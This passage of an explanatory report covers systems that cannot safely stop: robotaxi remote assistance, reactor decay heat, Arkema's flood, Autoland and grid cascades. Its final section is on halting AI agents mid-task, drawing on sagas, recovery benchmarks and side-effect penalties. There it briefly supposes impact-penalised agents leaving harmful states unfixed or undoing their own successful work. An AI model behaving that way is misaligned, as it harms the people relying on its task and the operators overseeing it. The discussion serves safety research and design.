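Even a working link delays the pictures and the replies. Companies told Markey's office that their average one-way delays ranged from about 80 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility, a shuttle operator, gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, Tesla's limit.

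No comparable threshold exists for remote assistance, and half a second hardly matters when the car is stationary. The operator's availability matters much more. The average number of operators at work is

operators busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request

If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, operators receive about 17 requests a minute. If a request takes an average of one minute to handle, this keeps about 17 operators busy. The company needs a few more than that because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length, cars would wait most of a minute on average with 17 operators, but only about five seconds with 20.

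Suppose an event like the San Francisco power failure makes each vehicle send a request every ten minutes. The fleet sends 100 requests a minute, which would occupy 100 operators. With 25 on duty, the backlog initially grows by 75 requests a minute.

The growth slows if cars stop while they wait, because a waiting car sends no further requests. After ten minutes, about 470 cars would have stopped. If the disturbance continued, the company would have only a quarter of the operators it needed, so the fleet would settle with about 750 cars stopped and 250 driving. Each request would take half an hour to resolve.

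Besides adding operators, a company can put cars in fast traffic lanes at the front of the queue, or apply one answer to every car at the same junction. It can also have moving cars park before they need help, as Waymo did during the power failure.

A similar calculation applies to recovery crews. If each of the 1,000 vehicles needs a crew once every 500 hours, and each job takes 90 minutes, three crews are busy on average. With only two, the queue grows by two vehicles every three hours. A car that cannot move will wait much longer for a crew than for a remote operator, so the number of crews may affect its risk more than the number of operators does.

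### What companies disclosed in 2026

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. Half of the agents worked in the Philippines. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that advice reaches the car in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A specialist team in the United States handles crashes, talks to police and arranges towing. Motional sends field staff to vehicles that its remote agents cannot help.

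None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often its vehicles request help, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars received. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. In a week, the fleet made more than 400,000 trips and drove more than 4 million miles. That allows at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time per trip, or about 11 seconds per mile. The true figure must be lower, since agents who answer within seconds spend part of their shift waiting for requests.

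Waymo's cars therefore do nearly all their driving without help, but the figures do not show whether 70 agents are enough when unusually many cars need help at once. Even with an average response time of seconds, there could have been a few hours when many cars waited much longer. The staffing figure may also be out of date, since Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by early 2026. This suggests that its vehicles have become better at passing such obstacles, but the percentages do not show whether the total number of requests has fallen.

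### Whether people are still needed

Automatic fallback still needs human backup, but it makes the job easier. A driver who has to take over a moving car has only seconds, while an operator whose car is waiting on the shoulder usually has minutes. If nobody responds, the car stays where it is instead of running off the road. The extra time to work out what is wrong answers one of Bainbridge's objections.

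The time available depends on where the car stopped and how long the queue for an operator is. A car in a motorway lane may exceed its safe waiting time before an operator looks at it. Approving a move can also create a new danger, much as restarting a plant can, because it puts a stationary car back into traffic.

The operator can do nothing about a car that fails to recognise its own problem, so Kröger and Brettin asked whether someone should monitor these vehicles continuously. Waymo's agents, by contrast, respond only to requests. Continuous monitoring would be expensive and would bring back the boredom that makes people poor monitors. If one person could watch ten cars, a fleet of 1,000 would need 100 people on duty, whereas about 20 could answer one request per vehicle per hour.

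Better automation will reduce routine requests, but not necessarily the surges. Suppose the fleet grows to 10,000 vehicles, each of which needs help only once every ten hours. On an ordinary day, the fleet occupies about 17 operators. If a power failure again makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 1,000 operators, up from 100 before the fleet grew. No company is likely to keep that many people ready for a rare event, so the cars in a large fleet must be able to wait somewhere safe for a long time without an answer.

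## Systems that cannot safely stop

A driverless car can wait for help on the hard shoulder, even if waiting there is risky. But a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, an aircraft that stops in mid-air falls, and a power station that disconnects to protect itself may contribute to a national blackout. In these systems, the obvious fallback state either is dangerous or is safe only while something else keeps working.

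### Heat that continues after a reactor shuts down

A nuclear reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Inserting the control rods stops fission within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Nobody can switch off this *decay heat*, so a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

The table shows how decay heat falls once a reactor shuts down after a long period at steady power. The last column is for a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power, enough to generate about 1,000 MW of electricity.

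| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat still produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 195 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 45 MW |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 12 MW |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 6 MW |

Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook, gives higher figures of about 7 per cent at shutdown, 2 per cent within an hour and 1 per cent within a day. The values depend on how long the reactor has run and at what power. Even the lower figure for one day, 12 MW, can boil away about 19 tonnes of water an hour.

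In 1948 the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation that engineers still use for quick estimates:

*P*(*t*)/*P*<sub>0</sub> ≈ 0.066 × [*t*<sup>−0.2</sup> − (*t* + *T*)<sup>−0.2</sup>]

*P*<sub>0</sub> is the power before shutdown, *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown, and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had run before shutdown. The small exponent means the heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

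If the reactor had been running for a year, the formula gives a total heat output for the first three days after shutdown equal to about 20 minutes at full power. Boiling away roughly 1,400 tonnes of cold water would absorb that much heat. That is a little more than half an Olympic swimming pool, so a designer can store the water at the plant.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake had damaged the incoming power lines, so emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site.

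At Unit 3, both emergency generators stopped at 15:38, according to the Government of Japan. The water had also drenched the pumps that carried heat to the sea and the switchgear that distributed electricity, so a spare generator alone would have helped little. Unit 3's batteries were not flooded and could still control a cooling pump driven by the reactor's steam, which gave the operators about a day and a half more time.

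Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that did not need a pump. Steam rose from the reactor into pipes running through a tank of water, where it condensed and ran back by gravity. But the operators had been switching the system on and off to avoid cooling the reactor too quickly, and it was off when the tsunami arrived. Its valves were also designed to close if their control circuits lost power. This would seal the reactor if a pipe broke, but in a flood the reactor needed the valves open. Simulations suggest that fuel damage began only four or five hours after the tsunami.

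The fuel in all three reactors melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant had backup power, but the industry assumed that a plant would never lose all its electricity for more than a short time, according to the UN nuclear agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (IAEA, 2015). Planners also hadn't considered a crisis in several reactors at once. Both assumptions depended on failures being independent, but the tsunami was a common cause of the failures.

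### Cooling without pumps or operators

Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has *passive* safety systems, which use gravity, natural circulation, condensation, evaporation and stored energy, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design*. These systems can still cool the reactor if the plant loses all mains and generator power.

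1. Hot water from the reactor rises into a heat exchanger inside a large tank. It gives up its heat, becomes denser and sinks back to the reactor.
2. The water in the tank eventually boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel shell around the reactor, and gutters return the water to the tank.
3. Water from another tank, on the roof, runs down the outside of the shell and evaporates. Air rising past the shell carries the heat away.

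The valves that start this process open when they lose power, unlike those on Unit 1's condenser. The plant still uses batteries for instruments and some controls, but the core cooling system needs neither pumps nor alternating-current power, according to an NRC training manual.

The AP1000's design document states that the core cooling system can keep the reactor safely shut down for 72 hours without operator action or outside power. It also states that the heat exchanger and the cooling of the steel shell can together remove decay heat "for an indefinite time". An NRC document that quotes both statements notes that the second has raised questions. NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* states that ordinary pumps may have to refill the passive systems or take over the cooling after 72 hours.

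By then the reactor needs much less cooling. By the formula above, a 3,000 MW reactor produces about 10 MW of heat three days after shutdown, which boils away about 14 tonnes of water an hour. One fire engine can pump several times that amount, if it can reach the plant and raise the water to the tank. The design therefore gives people three days to find a pump, instead of requiring them to respond within hours.

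Four AP1000 units entered commercial operation in 2018 and early 2019, according to Westinghouse's *AP1000 Station Blackout*. The 72-hour figure is still based on tests and calculations because normal operation does not reproduce a three-day blackout.

Smaller reactors can go longer without added water because they can have more water for each megawatt of heat. *Plant Safety in Response to Extreme Events* describes NuScale's design, in which up to 12 small reactors sit in an underground pool that can cool them for 30 days without being refilled. The designers expect the remaining heat to be low enough by then for natural convection to remove it.

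### Chemicals that have to stay cold

Unlike decay heat, which fades, some hazards last as long as the material does. Organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to make plastics, break down continuously and release heat. Each packaged product has a *self-accelerating decomposition temperature*, above which it can heat itself faster than it loses heat and eventually catch fire. At Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, this temperature ranged from −5 to 45 °C for 11 products that needed refrigeration. The plant kept them in seven warehouses at −29 to −18 °C. To keep them safe, the refrigeration had to keep running even after production stopped.

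Arkema had several layers of backup. Each warehouse had at least two refrigeration systems, and diesel generators could power them if the mains failed. Workers could also inject liquid nitrogen into a warehouse to cool it without electricity. As a last resort, they could move the peroxides to refrigerated lorry trailers, which could run for more than a week on a full tank.

Hurricane Harvey disabled these layers over three days in August 2017, in the order reported in CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018).

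| When | What the plant lost | How |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 27 August | Power to six of the seven warehouses, and one of the backup generators | The crew switched them off as the water rose |
| Monday, about 2 a.m. | Mains power to the whole site | Water reached the main transformers |
| Monday, by about 5 a.m. | The last generators | One failed in the flood; the crew shut down the other before the water reached its electrical parts |
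| Monday morning | Liquid nitrogen | Water covered the pipe connections |
| Monday | Forklifts and the trucks that moved the trailers | Water damaged their electrical parts |
| Monday and Tuesday | Five of the 11 trailers | Water got into the fuel tanks of two empty ones; three full ones sat in the flood and probably lost cooling |

The 12 workers who had stayed behind kept expecting the water to stop rising. On Sunday, after three warehouses had lost power, they reported that they did not expect to lose another. A supervisor with almost 40 years at the plant raised the nitrogen connections by a foot, which should have put them well above any flood the supervisor could imagine, but the connections were underwater by the next morning.

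Without forklifts, the crew carried about 2,160 containers by hand from the last warehouse to a trailer and finished around midnight by torchlight. The water outside was chest-high. Emergency responders took the crew away by boat on Tuesday and evacuated about 205 residents from within 1.5 miles (2.4 km) of the site.

One trailer caught fire on 31 August, and 21 people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes. Officials had closed the nearby highway after police reported a white cloud, then reopened it when two firefighters saw no sign of decomposition and the trailers' temperature data seemed normal. But only six of the nine loaded trailers could send data, and the cloud probably came from one that could not. The sensors also measured the temperature of the air in the trailers instead of the peroxides themselves. Two more trailers burned on 1 September.

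The other six were on higher ground and were probably still cold. Nobody could safely check or unload them, so on 3 September the responders deliberately burned the peroxides under controlled conditions. This left the site stable, and residents could go home.

### Why four layers gave so little protection

The CSB found that flooding was a common cause of failure across every layer of protection. The Arkema team that analysed the warehouses' hazards had recorded no flood risk, although the company's insurer had identified one in 2016. Long-serving employees couldn't remember more than two feet of water on the site. Harvey brought more than five feet to some areas, and the base of one warehouse generator was about two feet above the ground.

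Employees remembered a 2001 storm as the worst, but flood records suggest that storms in 1994 and 2015 caused more flooding there. CSB's *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences* points out that federal rules require companies to keep incident data for only five years. Still, the agency judged that the plant probably had enough protection for a 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, but Harvey exceeded the 500-year level.

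Another backup might not have helped. Suppose the mains fail once a year, and the generators, the nitrogen and the trailers each fail independently one time in ten. All three would fail together once in 1,000 years. If a flood that disables all three also comes once in 500 years, the plant loses cooling about once in 330 years.

Adding a fourth backup at ground level improves this only to about once in 480 years, because the flood disables that one too. Raising one of the original three above the flood level instead improves it to about once in 830 years, without new equipment.

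Arkema could also have kept less stock on site. The three trailers stuck in the flood held about 40 per cent of the containers, so with 40 per cent less stock, the six trailers on higher ground could have held everything. Moving the peroxides elsewhere as the storm approached would have been difficult. The CSB notes that only drivers with a hazardous-materials licence could transport them, so Arkema might have had to decide before the hurricane reached land.

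Life-support ventilation also must not stop, so a ventilator usually has a battery for power cuts, and staff keep a hand-squeezed breathing bag nearby in case the machine itself fails.

### Aircraft that have to reach a runway

An aircraft's fallback state is standing still on the ground, and getting there can take hours. Redundant computers in a fly-by-wire airliner help keep it flying until then. A train on fire in a long tunnel has a similar problem for a few minutes, so its driver should normally keep going until the train reaches open air or a place designed for evacuation.

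Airlines also limit how far they fly from a fallback airport. Without special approval, a twin-engined airliner generally has to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. Regulators approve longer distances for airlines that show their engines and maintenance are reliable enough. The rule makes some routes longer, but it keeps a suitable airport within reach if an engine fails.

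All this assumes that someone can fly the aircraft. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus, and both pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot had no way of reaching a fallback state, so it flew the aircraft to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died.

Garmin, an American electronics company, has developed Autoland, a system that can bring some smaller aircraft to a minimal-risk state. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilots seem unable to fly. It takes control, chooses an airport, reports its actions to air traffic controllers, and lands, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*.

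### The first emergency use of Autoland

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming the landing, and King Air Magazine reports that the company called it the first use of Autoland in an emergency. The aircraft dated from 1984, and its owner had added Autoland ten months before the landing.

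Early accounts, including AVweb's, said the pilot had become incapacitated. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported that, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the pilot had lost communication with controllers. It later emerged that the cabin had rapidly lost pressure and the two pilots had put on oxygen masks, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reported that Autoland had started automatically and that the pilots chose to leave it on and monitor it because conditions were complex. There were no passengers, and nobody was hurt.

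The landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a planned test. One success is weak evidence of reliability, though, because a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The pilots could also have taken over if something had gone wrong, so the emergency was easier than the one Autoland is meant for. Autoland replaces only the pilots, so it still needs an aircraft that can fly and a suitable runway within range.

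### Drones that lose their radio link

A small drone can land in more places than an airliner, but its pilot controls it over a radio link. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it should do when the link fails.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | Motors, position sensing | The battery runs down |
| Land immediately | Motors, height sensing | People, traffic or water below |
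| Return to the take-off point | Motors, navigation, enough battery for the trip | Obstacles on the way; a take-off point that has moved, such as a boat |
| Fly a planned route or circle | Almost everything, often for hours | Other aircraft; running out of fuel |

Many consumer drones let the pilot choose among the first three before take-off. Returning is a common default, and the drone typically climbs to a set height first to clear trees and buildings. Larger military drones often fly a planned route while their operators try to restore the link.

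A drone can return only if it turns back in time. A drone 3 km away that flies at 10 metres per second needs five minutes to get home in still air, but ten against a headwind of 5 metres per second. A fixed reserve of seven minutes would be enough on a calm day but would leave the drone almost a kilometre short in that wind. The software should therefore keep recalculating how much battery the return will take and turn the drone back when the reserve gets too small, even if the link is perfect.

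The response to a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link in Maryland and flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington. It should have turned back by itself, but a software fault prevented that. Operators eventually regained control and landed it safely.

### Flying with one pilot fewer

Autoland raises the question of whether airliners still need a second pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two ways of reducing the crew of large aircraft that now need two pilots. In the first, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In the second, which might follow later, a single pilot would fly the entire trip.

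For the first option, EASA concluded that with current cockpits it could not sufficiently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots at the controls. Its five concerns were detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before it could recommend going further.

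This finding shows that evidence is missing, which doesn't prove that flying with one pilot would be more dangerous. But sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, is a serious problem for the time condition in the second section. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can think clearly for only about 30 to 60 seconds. If the pilot at the controls fails to put on a mask, a colleague who has just woken in a bunk may not reach the cockpit in time.

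Cross-checks are needed for a different problem, which is mistakes made by a pilot who is awake and feels fine. A pilot who misreads an instruction or sets the wrong altitude may not realise it, and a system that only checks whether the pilot is responsive will not detect the error. A second pilot can notice the mistake, but two pilots are not fully independent, since one loss of pressure can disable both, as happened on the Helios flight. An automatic landing system would be useful in that case however many pilots are on board.

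EASA now plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology for aircraft with two pilots. Later, a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness might make smaller crews possible, but only if its benefit is first proven in normal two-pilot flights. This order is sensible because the second pilot remains available while the technology still makes mistakes. However, it means airlines keep paying for two pilots, perhaps for many years.

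### Power stations that disconnect together

A power station that disconnects from the grid when the voltage gets too high protects its own equipment. On 28 April 2025, so many generators in Spain did this within seconds that they helped black out mainland Spain and Portugal. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

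The cause involves *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many of the Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected let the voltage rise and made the next disconnection more likely. Power lines also raise the voltage when they are lightly loaded, and they carried less power as generators dropped out.

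| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula's grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

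The last time comes from the trade publication Digital Substation, which also reports that calculations made that morning showed the grid could withstand the loss of any single component. Passing this check did not protect the grid against many generators responding to the same voltage.

Let *g* be the number of megawatts that disconnect because of each megawatt already lost. If *g* stays below 1, an initial loss *D* grows to

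*D*/(1 − *g*)

and then stops. With *g* = 0.5, the loss of 355 MW in Granada would have grown to 710 MW. With *g* = 0.9, it would have reached 3,550 MW. At 1 or above, the losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect. In Spain each of the first three losses was larger than the one before, which fits a *g* above 1, although other changes on the grid also raised the voltage.

Several weaknesses made this worse. Spain allowed the voltage on its main 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Many generators' protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, but only manually. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

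The grid's automatic defences were designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. They disconnect some customers to restore the balance. These systems worked in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not the solar and wind power that people had quickly blamed, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The panel's findings mostly support this. Many solar and wind plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, but conventional power stations, which were supposed to help control voltage, did not do so effectively either.

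The remedy is to make generators stay connected through a disturbance for as long as they safely can, and help to correct it. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that the panel's solutions use existing technology. They include better voltage control, protection settings that suit the whole grid, and defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage. Owners of power stations must then accept more wear and some risk of damage to their equipment to protect everyone else. A regulator has to set such rules, because an owner who considers only one power station will prefer to disconnect early. A robotaxi company faces the same conflict when a stop that is safe for one car would block a city if the whole fleet stopped that way.

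### Four answers and their prices

Engineers have four main approaches when a system has no safe state to fall back to. Most systems need more than one, because none works indefinitely.

| Answer | Example | How long it lasts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by passive means | AP1000 cooling | 72 hours | Large tanks and structures; difficult to test under real conditions |
| Keep the function running | Arkema's refrigerated trailers | More than a week on a full tank, if they stay dry | Backup equipment that a common cause must not be able to reach |
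| Operate only where a fallback stays within reach | Twin-engined airliners | Normally up to 60 minutes to an airport | Longer routes, less range or smaller stocks |
| Keep capable people | Two airline pilots | A working shift | Wages, training, and sometimes danger to the people themselves |

Passive means work best against a hazard that fades. Three days of stored water are valuable to a reactor because it needs far less cooling after that. Three days of extra insulation would have been less useful at Arkema, because the peroxides would have needed just as much cooling on the fourth day. For a hazard that does not fade, keeping less of the material is usually better than postponing the problem.

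Limiting operation is often the easiest safeguard to check. An inspector can measure the distance to an airport or count the containers in a warehouse, but can't easily tell whether two backups would survive the same flood. It is also the safeguard companies have most reason to resist, because it loses them business every day to prepare for an emergency that may never happen.

If a design depends on people, its safety case should state what they would have to do, how long they would have, and whether they could do it without risking their lives. Relying on people looks cheapest on paper when they are already on site, but the Fukushima operators had to improvise in conditions they had not been trained for, often without the right equipment, and Arkema's crew waded through a flooded chemical plant in the dark. The AP1000 relies on people in a better way than most designs because its passive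 cooling gives them three days to prepare for a fairly simple job, refilling a tank.

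## Stopping an AI software agent partway through a task

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails, changing records or making payments. Its operator can easily stop it by cutting off the model's output, but the unfinished task may still cause harm, much as a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. An agent stopped between two payments may have bought a flight but no hotel room. If it had locked a shared file for editing, nobody else can change the file until someone removes the lock. Other programs may also be left waiting for the agent's reply.

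Requests the agent has already sent can also take effect after the halt. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a local rollback record cannot prove that a request to someone else's server has ended. An operator who checks for a payment right after the halt, finds none and pays again may therefore pay twice.

### A database move that stops halfway

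Suppose a company asks an agent to move 200,000 customer records to a new database. The agent plans four steps.

1. Copy the records, which takes six hours.
2. Redirect new entries to the new database.
3. Compare the copy with the original, which takes 20 minutes.
4. Delete the old database.

An operator halts the agent just after step 2. Nobody knows yet that the copying damaged 1,000 records. Customers and staff keep adding 50 entries a minute to the new database, so after four hours 12,000 entries exist only there.

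| Option | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The old database, untouched; available only before step 1 |
| Pause | An unchecked database in daily use, with more new entries every minute |
| Read-only operation | The same, although the agent can still look for damaged records |
| Undo the completed steps | The old database back in service, if someone carries over the new entries |
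| Finish to a checkpoint | The new database in use, with a list of the damaged records and the old database as a backup |

Refusing is the least disruptive option, so an agent should check before it starts that it has the permissions, time and budget to finish. Pausing works well during step 1, when everyone is still using the old database, but badly after step 2.

Customers can still add entries after the agent is made read-only. The operator could keep the problem from growing by making the new database read-only too, but then the company could not take orders. This is the same difficulty faced by the systems in the previous section whose service must continue.

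If the undo only redirects entries to the old database, the 12,000 new ones will disappear from view, so someone also has to transfer them. If a customer has changed a phone number in a damaged record, the undo should transfer only the new number, because copying the whole record would copy the damage into the old database.

Continuing to a checkpoint means completing step 3 and stopping before step 4. Another 1,000 entries arrive in those 20 minutes, compared with 30,000 during a ten-hour overnight pause. This is probably the best option if the agent stopped because it reached a spending limit, but it is a poor one if the operator halted the agent for behaving strangely, because its comparison may be wrong too. In that case, a separate, simpler program should do the comparison or the undo, much as a simple controller takes over from a complex one in the Simplex architecture.

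Tests could easily miss this problem. The dangerous period lasts 20 minutes out of 380, so testers who halted the agent at ten random moments would have a 58 per cent chance of missing it every time. They should instead halt the agent after each step.

### Undoing steps that others have already seen

Database engineers have dealt with half-finished work for decades. Their basic tool is the *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If a computer crashes after subtracting money from one account but before adding it to another, the database restores the first account. But a transaction can keep records locked until it finishes, so one that lasted six hours could delay anyone else who needs those records.

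Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. If the sequence cannot finish, the database runs *compensating transactions* to amend the part already done. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*n*</sub> be the steps, and let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the action that compensates for step *T*<sub>*i*</sub>. The database then performs either the whole task,

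*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*n*</sub>

or, if it has to give up after step *j*,

*T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*j*</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*</sub>, …, *C*<sub>1</sub>

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

The drawback is that other people and programs can see the result of each step as soon as it finishes, and may act on it before the compensation runs. A refund returns a customer's money but not the overdraft fee that the payment caused. An agent can send a correction to a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on the original.

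In *SagaLLM* (2025), Edward Chang and Longling Geng apply sagas to plans that several AI agents carry out together. Their software records which steps depend on which, and after a failure it uses this record to work out what to compensate for and in what order. In one example, a traffic alert disrupts a person's journey before a wedding. The software identifies the affected parts of the journey and the later errands, such as a visit to the tailor, that need a new plan or a compensating action.

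*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for using a language model to find the inputs for compensating actions. If the model supplied the wrong booking number, it would cancel the wrong booking, and mistakes become more likely after several retries have complicated the record the model works from. It is safer for ordinary code to store the booking number and the cancellation command when the agent makes the booking, so that the undo does not depend on the model.

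### Leaving the irreversible step until last

The company could have avoided most of its trouble by arranging the steps differently.

1. Copy the records while everyone keeps using the old database.
2. Send every new entry to both databases.
3. Compare the databases and repair any differences.
4. Read from the new database, but keep writing to both.
5. After a week without problems, and with a person's approval, delete the old database.

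If the agent halts after any of the first four steps, the old database is still complete. The operator can reverse step 1 by deleting the copy, step 2 by writing only to the old database, and step 4 by reading from the old database again. Only step 5, deleting the old database, is irreversible. If a halt interrupts the deletion, the operator should normally finish it, because a partly deleted database is useless and repeating the command does no harm.

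This plan costs more because the company pays for two databases for at least a week. An entry may also reach one database and not the other, so the software has to keep finding and fixing mismatches.

Some tasks involve many irreversible steps, so a designer can't simply postpone one of them. If an agent emails 10,000 customers about a price rise, the emails can't be unsent, and a halt after 4,000 leaves customers with conflicting information. The agent can at least write and check all the emails before sending any. This shortens the period in which a halt does harm from perhaps several hours to a few minutes.

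### How well agents recover in experiments

Researchers have published few measurements of recovery in AI agents, and none of those described here tested an operator's order to stop. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey of 435 works, singled out 27 and found that none of the 27 reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeds, how much is lost, or what resources it requires. The survey found no shared test for comparing methods.

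Four months later, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) presented a test with 36 office and software tasks, such as renewing a subscription, changing a database's structure and making a wire transfer. Its main results use 12 of them. An agent attempts each task twice under the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Comparing the two attempts shows whether an agent failed because it could not recover from the fault or because it could not do the task anyway.

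In the main experiment, a server makes the requested change but its confirmation never reaches the agent. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. In cases where they had succeeded in the normal run, they recovered from the fault only 46.7 per cent of the time. Agents that simply retried made a duplicate change, such as a second charge, in 53 per cent of trials.

Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They completed 79 per cent of normal runs, but with simple retries recovered in only 21 per cent of the trials where they had succeeded normally.

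One remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Keys helped only modestly at first, because only three of the 12 tasks used servers that supported them. When the researchers added support to all 12, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33 to 97 per cent, with no duplicates. Because the improvement came from the servers, a company choosing tools for its agents should check whether each one can recognise a repeated request.

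When the fault occurred also mattered. The next table shows the commercial models' results on four tasks that can stop in a half-changed state. As before, it counts only trials in which the agent succeeded normally.

| When the fault struck | Simple retry | Idempotency keys | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
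| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

The middle row is the closest to a halt partway through a task. All its successes came from one cloud-computing task, in which the agent could see that the new service already existed and went on to the next step. In a task using the version-control program Git, the interrupted command left a lock file behind, which blocked further attempts. In a storage task, the agent's check could not detect the partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded the data again. An agent therefore needs both a way to see the half-finished state and permission to repair it.

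These results are good evidence that retrying is not enough, but they don't show how well a carefully designed undo would work. Sah and colleagues left out sagas and restoring from checkpoints, explaining that an agent cannot take a snapshot of someone else's payment service and that their agents had no ready-made inverse actions. The tasks ran on simulated services with one fault at a time. There were only 12 tasks, so a different selection could have changed the averages considerably.

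### Why doing nothing is a poor default

The same problem arises in theoretical research on *side effects*, the unintended changes an agent makes while pursuing a goal. Many proposals penalise an agent for changing the world more than it needs to. They need a baseline to compare the agent's actions with, and an obvious one is doing nothing.

*Attainable utility preservation*, a method that Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, uses a penalty proportional to

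∑<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) measures how well the agent could achieve another goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. An action that greatly changes what the agent could do next gets a large penalty.

This comparison makes sense before an agent has started, when doing nothing leaves the world on its previous course, but it makes less sense in the middle of an action. If a car is rounding a bend, doing nothing means leaving the road, so steering safely counts as a large effect. In the database move, doing nothing after step 2 lets entries accumulate in an unchecked database. Redirecting entries to the old database would count as an impact, so an agent trained to avoid impacts might leave the problem alone.

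Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared other baselines. One is the situation before the agent started, but an agent that tried to restore it exactly might delete the 12,000 genuine entries, since they did not exist then. Another is the situation that would exist if the agent had never acted. Here that baseline is correct, because the new entries would be in the old database, but it also gives a successful agent a reason to reverse its own work afterwards.

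A better comparison for a halted agent is a stopping procedure worked out for each stage of the task. Doing nothing is one such procedure, and it is fine during step 1, but the designer has to show that it is safe at each later stage.

### A fast halt is not the same as a safe one

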